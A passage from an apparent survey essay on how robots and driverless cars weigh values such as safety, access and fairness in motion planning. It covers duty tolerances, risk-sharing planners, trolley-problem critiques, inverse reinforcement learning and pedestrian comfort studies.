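| Prima facie duties | Keep expected penalties within 9 | 8%, 7%, 19% |
| Virtue ethics | Drive as cautious exemplars do | 21%, 22%, 28% |
| Virtue ethics | Also avoid highways and places full of students | 41%, 94%, 30% |

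The percentages overstate the effect of ethical constraints, because the comparison car drives 10 miles an hour over the limit all the way. Compared with a car that obeys the limit, slowing down for crowds adds only about 6%. Two of the theories also produce identical percentages, since the cautious exemplars drive just as the longer list of forbidden situations requires. The specific rules or examples designers put into a framework seem to matter more than which philosophical theory it comes from.

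The planner can use up its tolerance for neglected duties in one part of a trip. On one trip, a car with a tolerance of 9 used it on the first road, where it sometimes sped and didn't slow down for heavy pedestrian traffic, then drove considerately the rest of the way. A delivery robot with a tolerance for blocking ramps would probably block them wherever moving away takes the most time, which could be the same few ramps every day. An average can therefore look acceptable even when all the lapses affect the same people.

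If a robot must never enter any situation on a forbidden list, its task can become impossible. Suppose the list includes "on a ramp while someone needs it". Someone could always turn up while the robot is on a ramp, so the robot can only rule out that situation by never using ramps, which means it can't cross the street. Svegliato and colleagues call such a system unrealizable and advise its developers to reconsider its moral implications.

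Seven experts in planning and robotics, who had no background in ethics, took part in a test of whether the separation helps developers. They programmed the same driving requirements in two ways. The car could commit at most one minor lapse per trip on average, and it could never speed among heavy pedestrian traffic. When the experts set duties and a tolerance, every policy met the requirements and used up the one permitted lapse. When they adjusted the rewards, most of the policies either broke the requirements or drove more slowly than necessary. Setting duties and a tolerance took 24 minutes on average, and adjusting the rewards took 45.

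Seven people is a small sample, and the task suited the tolerance method. A tolerance can directly express "at most once on average", whereas someone adjusting rewards has to find the values that produce that limit by trial and error. The result still supports the modest claim that developers who know the limit they want should state it as a limit. It doesn't help them choose the limit, and the penalties for the different duties still act as weights.

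### A pedestrian the car cannot see

A planner often has to weigh values without knowing who is there. Thornton (2018), in *Autonomous Vehicle Speed Control for Safe Navigation of Occluded Pedestrian Crosswalk*, simulated a car approaching a crossing that a large stationary vehicle hides from view. The planner estimates the probability that someone is crossing and updates it with each sensor reading, which includes how much of the scene is hidden. It then sets the car's speed to between zero and 100% of the speed it would otherwise choose.

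Engineers call this a partially observable Markov decision process, and in Thornton's version three numbers represented the values. The planner gained 100 points for reaching the end of the road, lost 50 for failing to yield to a pedestrian, and lost 5 for exceeding 6 metres per second when it couldn't see a pedestrian crossing. The 50-point penalty applies at every step in which the car keeps moving, so the total penalty depends on the number of steps. Finishing the trip therefore isn't necessarily worth twice as much as yielding, and nobody could work out the car's priorities from the three numbers alone.

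Thornton compared the planner with a simpler controller that slowed down in proportion to how much of the scene was hidden. The simpler controller sped up again too early and narrowly missed the hidden pedestrian. The planner slowed to about 2 metres per second and crept up behind the parked vehicle until it was too close to steer round it, which Thornton judged too conservative.

The weights were only part of the problem. At low speed the steering software didn't plan as far ahead, so it couldn't find a way round. The method used to solve the model also assumes that all uncertainty will disappear after the next step, so the planner assigns no value to a better view and won't edge forward to get one, the way a human driver would.

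Later that year, *Value Sensitive Design for Autonomous Vehicle Motion Planning* (Thornton, Lewis and colleagues, 2018) connected three values, safety, legality and mobility, to engineering specifications for a planner of this kind. It also reported real-time tests on an experimental car on a closed course. Thornton's doctoral thesis, *Autonomous vehicle motion planning with ethical considerations* (2018), added a second round of design and more tests on the car. These tests show that such a planner can run fast enough to drive a real vehicle, but they are weaker evidence about how it would treat pedestrians on an ordinary street.

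*A Hybrid Control Design for Autonomous Vehicles at Uncontrolled Intersections* (Kapania, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2019) describes the reward in Thornton's thesis planner as having four terms, for legality, safety, efficiency and smoothness. Kapania and colleagues compared their version of the planner with their own controller, which switches between driving normally, yielding, braking hard and speeding up. Each handled 750 simulated crossings with the pedestrian in view, and both kept a safe distance. The planner slowed down for people waiting at the kerb in case they stepped out, while the controller drove on unless they started to cross. Kapania and colleagues count the controller's behaviour as a gain in efficiency.

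Whether it is a gain depends on whose time counts. Kapania and colleagues list pedestrians as stakeholders, but one of their efficiency requirements is that the car should not yield until a pedestrian starts to cross. The time a pedestrian spends waiting isn't among the requirements. A pedestrian might well call the slower planner the more courteous one. (The comparison may also undersell that planner. Thornton's model distinguishes distracted, walking and stopped pedestrians, but Kapania and colleagues set everyone to "stopped".)

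### Planning when people disagree about ethics

All these methods need somebody to supply the ranking or the weights, and the people consulted may disagree. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues, 2025) lets designers rank several moral theories or leave them tied. It chooses between plans by adapting the philosopher Sven-Ove Hansson's procedure of hypothetical retrospection. This involves imagining each way a decision could turn out and asking whether it would then look like a mistake.

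The planner records an objection to an outcome if, according to some moral theory, another plan led to a better outcome and could have been expected to do better beforehand. A reasonable gamble that fails therefore draws no objection. The planner counts the objections to each outcome, multiplies that count by the outcome's probability, and adds up the results to get each plan's total, which Kolker and colleagues call its non-acceptability. It then picks the plan with the lowest total.

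The test case is an old dilemma in which Hal has lost his insulin and could steal some from his neighbour Carla, who may need it herself. In every ten minutes without insulin, Hal has a 60% chance of dying and Carla has a 10% chance. When Hal's welfare and Carla's are tied, the planner has Hal steal the insulin, with a non-acceptability of 0.109. Adding an absolute rule against stealing doesn't change the decision but raises the non-acceptability to 0.237. If the rule allows stealing with compensation, the non-acceptability is 0.147 and Hal leaves as much money as he can.

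When Carla's welfare strictly outranks Hal's, no risk to Carla is permissible, so Hal has to wait at home and will almost certainly die. The plan's non-acceptability is zero, even though Hal may still have a complaint, because the procedure discards objections from a lower-ranked theory whenever a higher-ranked one prefers the plan. The score can therefore fail to show a dilemma when the ranking is strict.

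Applying the procedure to the invented figures for the ramp shows a different problem with tied theories. If safety and access are treated as two tied theories, staying scores 2, because it is certain to block the wheelchair user for longer and so draws objections in every outcome. Backing off scores about 0.000003, because it draws an objection only if it leads to a collision that staying would have avoided. The robot backs off, which seems right. But the objections show only which plan did better, not by how much. If backing off saved the person a tenth of a second instead of 27 seconds, the scores would be the same, and the robot would triple the risk of a collision for almost no benefit.

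Designers could reduce this problem by giving each theory a threshold, as with the safety rule above. Alternatively, according to Kolker and colleagues, earlier work by Ecoffet and Lehman gives each theory a limited budget of votes and has designers state how much credence they give it. This avoids a strict ranking, but someone still has to choose the credences.

Kolker and colleagues' planner also discards any plan whose expected cost exceeds a budget, and picks the most acceptable of the rest. Without the budget, a robot could always do a little more good and might never finish its task. A delivery robot on a busy corner, for example, could back off for one person after another all afternoon.

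The method is far from ready for use on a robot on a pavement. The insulin problem has only 286 combinations of situation and time, and the planner solved it in under a tenth of a second on a laptop. But the number of possible histories can grow exponentially with the length of the plan, and Kolker and colleagues recommend the method for small problems that need careful ethical scrutiny. Designers could use it to examine a few difficult encounters before they settle a robot's priorities.

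### What does a weight mean in practice?

Roff (2018), in *The folly of trolleys*, argues that the debate about driverless cars has focused too much on the trolley problem, in which someone must choose who dies in an unavoidable accident, and that other design choices in the mathematics of these systems matter far more morally. The examples here support that view. Doubling the penalty for a collision made a wheelchair user wait ten times as long, and a pedestrian's waiting time was left out of the calculation because nobody listed it as a requirement.

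Rankings and limits can hide judgements as well as weighted sums can. Choosing a limit of 5 in a million over 2 in a million is a judgement, even though the number looks technical, and the lower limit would have kept the robot on the ramp. Weighted sums are harder to inspect mainly because the effect of each weight depends on the others.

They do have one advantage, which is that anyone who knows the weights can translate them into consequences. On the invented figures, backing off adds two collisions per million manoeuvres, or one in every 500,000. Over those 500,000 manoeuvres it spares wheelchair users 27 seconds each, about 3,750 hours in all, and delays deliveries by about 3,470 hours. A robot with *w* above 5/3 accepts that exchange and a robot with *w* below it refuses. A city council couldn't sensibly debate whether *w* should be 1.5 or 2, but it could debate whether 3,750 hours of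 people stuck in the road are worth one collision and some late lunches. (It would also want to know who is likely to be hit, which a total doesn't show.)

A regulator could ask companies for this kind of translation without seeing their code. It could specify a dozen standard encounters, such as the one on the ramp, and require each company to state how long a person must wait, or how small the added risk must be, before its robot gives way. Testers could then stage the encounters and check the waiting times.

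They couldn't check the risks in the same way. Distinguishing a risk of one in a million from a risk of three in a million takes millions of recorded manoeuvres, and a new robot has none. Until a fleet has that experience, its designers must take their risk estimates from simulations or other machines, and an error in those estimates can change the robot's decision as easily as a change in the weights.

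## How should a robot divide risk among the people around it?

A driverless car is travelling between a truck on its left and a cyclist on its right. Keeping further left makes a collision with the truck more likely, and the car's passengers would probably be hurt worse than the people in the truck. Keeping further right puts the cyclist in more danger. *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, 2024) uses this example to explain that a car's position on the road divides risk between people, even on a trip without a crash. Braking and following distance do the same, according to *Autonomous driving new algorithm distributes risk fairly*, an article from the IEAI, an AI ethics institute in Munich.

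Two cars could therefore pose the same total risk even if one puts nearly all of it on cyclists. Manufacturers may have a motive to build that car. Geisslinger cites research in which people agreed that cars should minimise overall risk but preferred a car that would put their own safety first.

### From crash dilemmas to everyday risk

The trolley problem, which shaped much of the early debate about driverless cars, comes from a case the philosopher Philippa Foot described in 1967. The driver of a runaway trolley can stay on course and kill five workmen, or steer onto another track and kill one.

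The Moral Machine, an online survey published in 2018, collected 40 million responses to similar choices from millions of people. In one, a car with failed brakes can either continue and kill three elderly people who are crossing against the signal, or swerve and kill its three passengers, one of them a boy. Respondents tended to save larger groups, young people, and people who were obeying the rules.

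They also had to choose a side, which seems to have shaped the results. *Enter Technico* (Hölzer, 2025) describes a smaller study by Bigman and Gray that let people choose to treat both sides equally. With that option, the share who preferred to save people of high social status fell from 79.7% to 12.7%. Even the preference for saving more lives may depend on the format. A recent book reports that 81.6% of participants still preferred to save more lives when they could choose equal treatment, but Hölzer checked the supplementary data and found that 81.6% was apparently the share who chose equal treatment.

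Other objections apply to crash dilemmas in general. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich doubts that cars will face them, because a car going slowly enough to choose its victim could probably avoid the crash, and at higher speeds it would have too little control to choose. Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids note that the outcomes in a dilemma are certain, whereas a real car can only estimate how likely each outcome is. Hölzer, who works on driving ethics for Mercedes-Benz, says current systems can't reliably detect a person's age or status, and can't always count the people in front of them.

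### What can dilemmas still teach?

Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, argues that trolley problems would be useful even if no car ever faced one. Physicists learn about real gases from a law about ideal gases, which don't exist, and Keeling thinks simplified cases can likewise isolate what matters morally.

In one of Keeling's examples, a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. A driverless car can brake, in which case the crowd will die, or accelerate into the motorcyclist, killing the rider but saving everyone else. If the amount of harm were all that mattered, the car would have to accelerate. Keeling thinks it is allowed to brake, so something else must matter too, perhaps the difference between killing people and letting them die.

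He also answers the point about certainty. A planner that weighs uncertain outcomes still needs a measure of how bad each outcome would be, and dilemmas can help designers decide that. But he accepts that nobody should turn dilemmas directly into crash instructions, because the car wouldn't have enough information to follow them.

This seems right, but it gives dilemmas a limited role. A dilemma can give a designer reason to include a factor in the planner's formula, but the designer can't use it to work out how much room to leave a cyclist, because that depends on how much a small chance of injury should count.

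### A planner that shares out risk

In *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022) tried to answer that question for ordinary driving, drawing on advice from two official bodies. A German ethics commission concluded in 2017 that cars must not weigh lives against one another, sacrifice bystanders or consider characteristics such as age and gender. It accepted programming that reduces the number of injuries, provided (on Geisslinger's reading) that this lowers everyone's risk to the same extent. In 2020, a European Commission expert group recommended treating dilemmas as an extreme case of risk management. It wanted cars to distribute risk according to shared ethical principles and to make up for the greater vulnerability of people such as cyclists.

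The planner generates many possible paths and estimates the risk that each path poses to each road user. Risk is again probability times harm, with harm rated from 0 to 1. The probability comes from a neural network that predicts where other people will go. The harm comes from a formula fitted to American crash records, which uses the change in speed that a collision would cause:

> Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 v_A v_B cos α)

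Here *m* is mass, *v* is speed, α is the angle between the two directions of travel, and the formula gives the change in speed of party A. Suppose a 1,500 kg car travelling at 10 metres per second hits a cyclist from behind. The cyclist is travelling at 5 metres per second and weighs 90 kg with the bicycle. The cyclist's speed changes by 4.7 metres per second and the car's by 0.3. The planner treats the collision as far worse for the cyclist, both because of this difference and because it uses a separate harm formula for people with no vehicle around them.

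The planner then applies a maximum acceptable risk. If any path stays below this limit, the planner ignores every path above it. If none does, it disregards speed and comfort and chooses the path with the least risk. In one of Geisslinger's simulations, a car comes up behind a slow scooter on a road with heavy oncoming traffic. The car overtakes when there is no limit, but stays behind the scooter when the limit is one ten-millionth, although nobody wrote a rule about overtaking.

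The planner scores the remaining paths partly on speed and comfort and partly on how they distribute risk. The risk score has four terms:

> J_Risk = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M − w_B J_R

J_B is the average of everyone's risk. J_E is the average difference between any two people's risks, so it is zero when everyone has the same risk. J_M is based on the greatest harm that the path could cause, however unlikely. J_R reduces the weight of a person's risk if they are responsible for it. Each *w* is a weight. (The preprint prints J_B again as the last term, but its text shows that J_R is meant.)

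### Equal shares or a lower total?

The first two terms can conflict. In an invented example, plan A gives the car a risk of 1 and a cyclist a risk of 9, in some small unit, while plan B gives each a risk of 6.

| | Car | Cyclist | Average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 1 | 9 | 5 | 8 |
| Plan B | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |

If the weight on the average is 1 and the weight on equality is *w*, plan A scores 5 + 8*w* and plan B scores 6. The planner chooses the plan with the lower score, so it picks plan B once *w* is above 0.125. Compared with plan A, plan B lowers the cyclist's risk by 3 but raises the car's by 5.

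Whether that is fair depends partly on who is in the car. Passengers chose the trip and benefit from it, which is a reason to ask them to accept some extra risk for the cyclist's sake. If the car is empty, nobody in it can be injured, so Plan B is better on both terms, whatever their weights.

### What happened in 2,000 simulated scenarios

Geisslinger and colleagues compared their planner with two others in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios. One was a selfish planner that considered only the risk to its own car, and the other ignored risk altogether. Geisslinger's dissertation gives detailed results and also tests three of the terms separately. The table adds up the harm from every simulated crash, with each injury scored between 0 and 1:

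| Planner | Own car | Cyclists, pedestrians and other vulnerable people | Other road users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores risk | 12.30 | 7.75 | 8.63 | 28.68 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 3.41 | 3.16 | 15.54 |
| Average risk only | 9.32 | 1.58 | 4.00 | 14.90 |
| Equality only | 14.74 | 0.89 | 4.61 | 20.24 |
| Worst harm only | 16.26 | 5.10 | 6.55 | 27.91 |
| All three combined | 9.48 | 1.50 | 4.23 | 15.21 |

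(Geisslinger reports one figure for everyone outside the car and another for the vulnerable people among them. The "other road users" column is the difference.)

The combined planner did 56% less harm to vulnerable people than the selfish one. Total harm fell by only about 2%, because the car's occupants and other road users suffered more. Geisslinger describes this as a shift from vulnerable people to the car, but on these figures other road users took on about twice as much of the extra harm as the car's occupants.

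Most of the benefit came from counting other people's risk. A planner that minimised average risk protected vulnerable people almost as well as the combined planner, with slightly lower total risk. Using the equality term alone protected them best but increased total risk by about a third. Minimising the worst possible harm did nearly as badly as ignoring risk.

The risk ceiling affected total harm more than these refinements did. When Geisslinger added a maximum acceptable risk of one in 100,000 to the combined planner, total harm fell from 15.21 to 12.00. With a stricter ceiling of one in a million, it rose to 12.73. Geisslinger attributes this rise to the simulation, in which other vehicles follow fixed paths and may drive into a car that slows down.

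That limitation affects all the results, since real drivers and pedestrians usually try to avoid a crash. Geisslinger's team also left the responsibility term out of the tests because it depends on how people react to one another. Many of the scenarios are deliberately difficult, so the figures don't show how often such a car would crash in normal traffic. There were also few crashes, so small differences between planners may be due to chance.

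The weights in the combined planner came from a survey of 247 people, who answered nine questions about how to divide risk without knowing which road user they would be. The average weights were 0.53 for average risk, 0.35 for worst harm and 0.12 for equality. (The original article used equal weights and found a similar shift in risk.) The participants weren't a representative sample, and Geisslinger calls the averages a compromise rather than a consensus. Participants also couldn't see what their answers would lead to. They gave worst harm nearly three times the weight of equality, although worst harm performed much worse when Geisslinger tested each term alone.

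It is also debatable whether the planner meets the German commission's condition, though Geisslinger thinks it does. Compared with the planner that ignores risk, the combined planner reduced harm for every group, by 23% for the car's occupants, 51% for other road users and 81% for vulnerable people. These unequal reductions favour the most vulnerable, so a strict reading of the condition would conflict with the European group's advice to make up for vulnerability.

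### Do the principles fit together?

*Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms* (Kirchmair and Paulo, 2023) criticised the planner soon after the planner was published. According to the summary in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026), the criticism is that some of the principles have been taken out of context and may directly conflict with each other in some scenarios.

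The worst-harm term illustrates both problems. It comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that a just society should arrange its basic institutions to benefit the worst-off. A car choosing a path is in a different situation, because nearly every path carries a tiny chance of a terrible crash. Suppose one path has a one-in-a-million chance of causing harm of 0.9, and another has a one-in-ten chance of causing harm of 0.5. The worst-harm term favours the second path, although its risk is more than 50,000 times higher.

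Giving weight to equality can also favour a plan that raises one person's risk without lowering anyone else's. Suppose the only alternative to plan A is plan C, which gives the car and the cyclist a risk of 9 each. Plan C is worse for the car and no better for the cyclist. But if equality and the average have equal weights, plan A scores 13 and plan C scores 9, so these two terms favour plan C. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection. The survey's weights avoid the problem in this case because they give equality less than a quarter of the weight of the average.

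Geisslinger's dissertation argues that any single principle gives an unacceptable result in some scenario, so designers need several, and some conflict between them is inevitable. This is a reasonable defence of combining principles, but it doesn't show that his are the right ones. He presents the planner as a first suggestion rather than a finished ethical theory. Judging by the simulation results, a designer could drop the worst-harm term and lose very little.

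### Whose view of the risk?

Tolksdorf and colleagues also object that the planner assesses risk only from the car's side. A car overtaking through another driver's blind spot may be able to predict its own motion exactly, but the other driver can't. The two may also suffer different injuries in a collision. They say the earlier planner accounts for neither difference. This seems too harsh, since its formula assigns different amounts of harm to the car and the cyclist, but the planner doesn't estimate how well other people can predict the car.

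They built a planner that does this, and ran it in 683 simulated scenarios: 547 at T-junctions, 71 where traffic merges and 65 based on recordings from an American highway. An egoistic version minimised risk from the car's point of view, an altruistic version minimised it from everyone else's, and a collective version minimised the average of the two.

Compared with the egoistic version, the collective one exposed the car to 7.5% to 8.7% more risk and reduced the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3%. It drove cautiously when others would find the car hard to predict. In one merging scenario, it accelerated into a narrow gap when the other drivers' uncertainty was low, but waited for a larger gap when their uncertainty was higher.

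The altruistic version had the highest overall risk. It put the car in much more danger without making other people consistently safer than the collective version did. Self-sacrifice is therefore a poor general rule for a car with passengers. A delivery robot has nobody inside, so its designers can let it be damaged to spare a pedestrian, as long as it doesn't fall into someone else's path.

These percentages measure changes in the planner's own risk score, which the collective version was designed to minimise, rather than changes in injuries. The other road users again didn't react to the car, and the researchers assigned low, moderate or high uncertainty to them by hand, because models of how predictable a car is to other people are still at an early stage. The tests were also set at junctions and on highways, so they show little about how such a planner would treat people on a pavement.

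### Risks that neither planner counts

Both planners consider only collisions that involve the robot. Geisslinger and Tolksdorf's team each assume that the robot's path doesn't affect the risk of a collision between two other parties.

That assumption is false on the kerb ramp, where a robot that stays still keeps the wheelchair user in the road. Neither planner would count the danger from passing cars. The same gap appears in Keeling's motorcyclist example. Keeling thinks a planner of this kind may brake, and it might well, but only because it doesn't count the deaths in the crowd.

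Designers could fix part of this by adding a penalty for keeping anyone in a traffic lane. They would need to estimate how dangerous the lane is, but a rough estimate would be better than treating the danger as zero.

Estimates can also be worse for some people than others. Hölzer notes that children are harder for sensors to detect because they are smaller. If a robot notices a child half a second later than an adult, the child faces more risk even though the formula weights them equally.

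### Should people who break the rules count for less?

The responsibility term would deliberately give some people's risk less weight. Geisslinger and colleagues' planner calculates where each person could physically and legally go. If a collision would happen somewhere a person could reach only by breaking a traffic rule, the planner treats that person as responsible and reduces the weight of their risk by a fraction *r*. The fraction must stay below 1 so that everyone's safety still counts.

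Suppose the cyclist in the invented example has gone through a red light and *r* is 0.6. The cyclist's risk now counts only 40% as much in the average, which becomes 2.3 for plan A and 4.2 for plan B. The equality weight needed to choose plan B rises from 0.125 to about 0.24. The survey's weights give an equality weight of about 0.23, so a planner using only these two terms switches to plan A, and the cyclist again bears nine times the car's risk.

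(The printed formula for J_R omits the division by the number of people. Taken literally, it would reward the planner in this example for increasing the cyclist's risk. The researchers say they want to prevent exactly that, so they presumably intended the division.)

One argument for such a discount is that it seems unfair to protect someone who is breaking the rules by endangering someone who is obeying them. In Bigman and Gray's study, 53.1% of participants preferred to spare the rule-followers even when they could choose equal treatment. Geisslinger and colleagues also worry that people will step in front of driverless cars because they know the cars will stop.

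The public doesn't clearly support the discount, though. In *Self-driving but guided by people*, Reed, Houghton and colleagues (2023) surveyed more than 2,000 people in the UK and held two workshops about a self-driving bus. They found broad support for the principle that "all road users should be protected equally". The discount would also deter people only if they knew about it and thought about it before stepping into the road, which a small child would not.

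A robot also has trouble judging who is at fault. Geisslinger and colleagues acknowledge that a pedestrian who runs into the road may be careless or fleeing an attacker. Geisslinger adds that a driver who seems to be at fault may be reacting to another vehicle that the car can't detect.

There are better ways to protect people who follow the rules. Hölzer proposes that cars facing a crash should brake by default instead of swerving, partly because swerving can endanger people who were not involved. This protects them without making anyone's injuries count for less, though it suits cars in traffic better than robots on ramps. Geisslinger and colleagues also assign a little responsibility to every motor vehicle based on its mass, because heavier vehicles are more dangerous to others on the road. That is easier to defend because it requires no judgement about anyone's behaviour.

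Giving less weight to the safety of people who break rules is hardest to defend when the robot has caused the violation. If a robot blocks a curb ramp, a wheelchair user may be stuck in the road after the lights change, when they may no longer have any right to be there. The planner would then count them as responsible for being in the road and give their safety less weight, even though the robot trapped them there.

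## Can a robot learn values by watching people?

People walking on a pavement constantly trade one value against another. They walk a little further to avoid brushing past a stranger, or cut close because they are late. A robot's designers could record these choices and infer how much weight people give each value, instead of setting the weights by survey or guesswork. This method is called inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a machine is given a reward, which is a cost function with the sign reversed, and learns by trial and error how to earn it. The inverse method uses recorded behaviour to search for a reward that would explain it.

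*Learning Early Social Maneuvers for Enhanced Social Navigation* (2024) gives a reason to have robots learn by watching people: designers who write a reward by hand have to make unproven assumptions about what counts as sociable.

### Working backwards from a swerve

Suppose a camera films people walking past someone who is standing on a wide pavement. Each walker can go straight on, swerve a little or swerve a lot. (The numbers are invented.)

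| Path | Gap left | Extra walking | Distance inside a 1.5-metre personal space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on | 0.5 m | None | 1.0 m |
| Small swerve | 1.0 m | 0.1 m | 0.5 m |
| Large swerve | 1.5 m | 0.4 m | None |

The designers assume that people are roughly minimising a cost, and they choose what it contains:

> cost = extra walking + *w* × distance inside the personal space

Here *w* is the number of metres someone would walk to avoid intruding by one metre. The penalty is *w* for going straight on, 0.1 + 0.5*w* for the small swerve, and 0.4 for the large one. The small swerve has the lowest penalty when *w* is between 0.2 and 0.6, so a person who takes it could have any weight in that range. In general, many different rewards can explain the same behaviour.

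People also vary, and they don't always pick the cheapest path. A common fix is to assume that cheaper paths are more likely:

> probability of a path ∝ exp(−β × cost)

A high β means that people nearly always choose the cheapest path, and a β of zero means that they choose at random. If 20 people in 100 go straight on, 50 make the small swerve and 30 make the large one, then:

- ln(50/20) = β(0.5*w* − 0.1)
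- ln(30/50) = β(0.5*w* − 0.3)

Subtracting one equation from the other gives β ≈ 7.1, so *w* ≈ 0.46. The designers can now put 0.46 into the robot's cost function.

A robot that only copied people would learn to keep one metre away when passing, but it would have no example to follow when a parked van left room for only 0.8 metres. A cost function can still score the remaining paths.

Baghi and Dudek (2021) applied the method to real crowds in *Sample Efficient Social Navigation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, learning navigation policies from public recordings of pedestrians. The simple example ignores how people in a crowd react to one another. *Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Real World Unstructured Pedestrian Crowds* (2024) extends the method to infer several people's rewards together.

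### Treating behaviour as evidence

A robot that infers a person's goals shouldn't simply adopt them as its own. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a robot that watches someone make coffee every morning. The robot should learn that the person wants coffee, without coming to want coffee for itself.

"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" models the situation as a game in which a person and a robot receive the same reward, but only the person knows what it is. The robot starts with a range of possible rewards and narrows it by watching the person. This gives the person a reason to teach, which can mean behaving differently from usual. In one example, the two make office supplies, and the person values a staple at 0.51 and a paperclip at 0.49. The person can make two items, and the robot can then make either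 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

Two staples are worth 1.02 to the person, and one of each item is worth 1.00. But a robot that sees the person make two staples will infer a strong preference for staples and make 90 more, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person therefore gains 4.1 by giving up 0.02. In simulations with 500 randomly chosen rewards, demonstrations designed to teach worked better than efficient ones.

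Pedestrians are not trying to teach a delivery robot. The game also has only one person in it, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left groups of people with competing goals to future work. A later paper, *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018), made larger problems solvable and dropped the assumption that the person acts rationally, but it still had only one person and one robot.

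The idea still matters for a robot that nobody is supervising, because the robot can treat bystanders' reactions as corrections. If someone stops short or steps back, the robot can take a second or two to raise its estimate of how much space they want, without waiting for a remote operator. Anca Dragan, who co-wrote the paper, said in *Anca Dragan Interview* (Conn, 2017) that machines should be uncertain about their objectives and treat what people do as "valuable observations" about those objectives.

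Uncertainty alone doesn't make a robot cautious, though. The 2016 paper proves that once the robot can learn nothing more, its best policy is to act on its average estimate. Suppose the robot estimates that *w* is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.8. The average is 0.45, so it makes the small swerve, just as it would if it were certain that *w* was 0.45. If *w* is actually 0.8, the robot passes too close every time.

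### What if the designer forgot something?

Most robots will also have a cost function that somebody wrote. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, argue that a robot should treat this, too, as evidence of what the designer wanted. They assume that a designer chooses a reward because it produces good behaviour in the situations the designer has in mind:

> probability of the written reward ∝ exp(β × true value of the behaviour it produces in those situations)

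The robot then works backwards to the rewards its designer might have meant. If engineers develop a delivery robot on paths without kerb ramps, even a heavy penalty for blocking ramps would make no difference to its behaviour there. Leaving out that penalty therefore gives the robot no evidence that its designers don't mind if it blocks ramps. The weight they put on lateness is better evidence of what they want, because changing it would have changed how the robot behaved during development.

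The robot also has to plan cautiously, by choosing the plan with the smallest worst-case penalty under any plausible reward. In the swerve example, if *w* could be 0.1 or 0.8, the worst-case penalties are 0.8 for going straight, 0.5 for the small swerve and 0.4 for the large one, so the robot makes the large swerve.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in a simulated grid. The designer wrote a reward for maps of dirt and grass, and the robot had to cross maps that were 5% lava. A robot that took its reward literally often drove into the lava, while one that used inverse reward design mostly avoided it. The second robot did less well when software first sorted the terrain into known types, because the software could mistake lava for something familiar. A pavement robot would have the same trouble if its vision system labelled a mobility scooter as a parked bicycle.

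This kind of caution has drawbacks, because the robot avoids unfamiliar things that are good as well as those that are bad. It also needs a reference point for comparing plans. One that the researchers tried makes the robot stay where it is when it is very unsure. They call this desirable, but it is the wrong thing to do on a kerb ramp. A different reference point, based on the robot's usual behaviour in the original setting, did best in their tests. The researchers also expect robots to need to ask their designers follow-up questions, but a traffic light would change before the designers could answer.

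According to *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), the method also requires the robot to know the training environment and the set of rewards its designer could have chosen. A company that wanted to use the method would have to record where it developed the robot and what it never tried there.

### Asking people how it felt

The swerve example treats walking further as a sign that people value space. Researchers can check such inferences by asking people directly. In *Empirical Prediction of Pedestrian Comfort in Mobile Robot–Pedestrian Encounters*, Jafari, Nguyen and Liu (2026) had 32 volunteers walk towards a robot in a hallway 3.2 metres wide and rate their comfort from 1 to 5. The robot moved at 1.4 metres per second, about walking pace, for half the volunteers and at 2.8 metres per second for the rest. Each volunteer did five trials, and 158 of the 160 trials were usable. An operator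 steered the robot, but the volunteers believed it was driving itself.

Average comfort was 4.04 at the lower speed and 3.56 at the higher one. Comfort was most closely related to the shortest projected time to a collision, though the relationship was moderate. The closest distance and the speed came next. The sideways gap and the sharpness of the robot's turn had no statistically significant relationship with comfort.

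The researchers combined all six of their measures into a predictor that classed each encounter as comfortable (a rating of 4 or 5) or not. They report an odds ratio of 3.67, meaning that the odds of a person being comfortable were 3.67 times as high when it predicted comfort as when it didn't. But the predictor was right in only 96 of 145 trials (66%), one more than if it had always guessed "comfortable". It also classed 18 of the 50 uncomfortable encounters as comfortable. The researchers acknowledge that they tested it on the same trials they had used to build it, so it would probably do worse on new people. The volunteers were aged 23 to 41 and already inclined to trust robots.

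The study is a useful guide to what designers should measure, but a planner shouldn't rely on this predictor yet. Timing seems to matter in other experiments too. In a pilot with ten people, *Look Further* (2026) found that people preferred a robot that moved to the side of a corridor, but felt less safe when it moved aside abruptly two or four metres away from them. Six metres was still uncomfortably close, and some people found ten confusing, so the researchers chose eight. A cost function that counts only the gap at the moment of passing would not account for when the robot moves aside.

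### Do learned preferences travel?

A robot may learn in one city and work in another. Marpally, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ACME*, recorded people and robots at eight sites in the United States, Germany, Spain, Japan and Singapore, using seven robots, including robot dogs and suitcase-shaped guides. Seven of the sites were university campuses and one was a science museum. The dataset has about 29 hours of recordings from the robots and 43.5 hours from overhead cameras, with about 72,000 pedestrian paths.

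People mostly passed each other on the right in Germany and the United States. In Japan and Singapore they tended to pass on the left, but less clearly in narrow corridors. A robot that had learned to keep right in Michigan would start on the wrong side in Singapore. In open areas, people kept a fairly similar amount of space in front of them across sites, so that preference may transfer better between places.

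Marpally and colleagues also tested software that predicts where pedestrians will go. They trained five predictors on older, mostly outdoor recordings and had each make 20 guesses about a person's next 4.8 seconds, scoring only the best guess. The newest predictor's average error was 0.21 metres on the older recordings and 0.54 metres on moving people in ACME. By the end of the 4.8 seconds, it was off by 1.06 metres in ACME, more than the difference between going straight and making a large swerve. A predictor from 2021 did just as well on ACME, so later improvements on the older recordings hadn't carried over.

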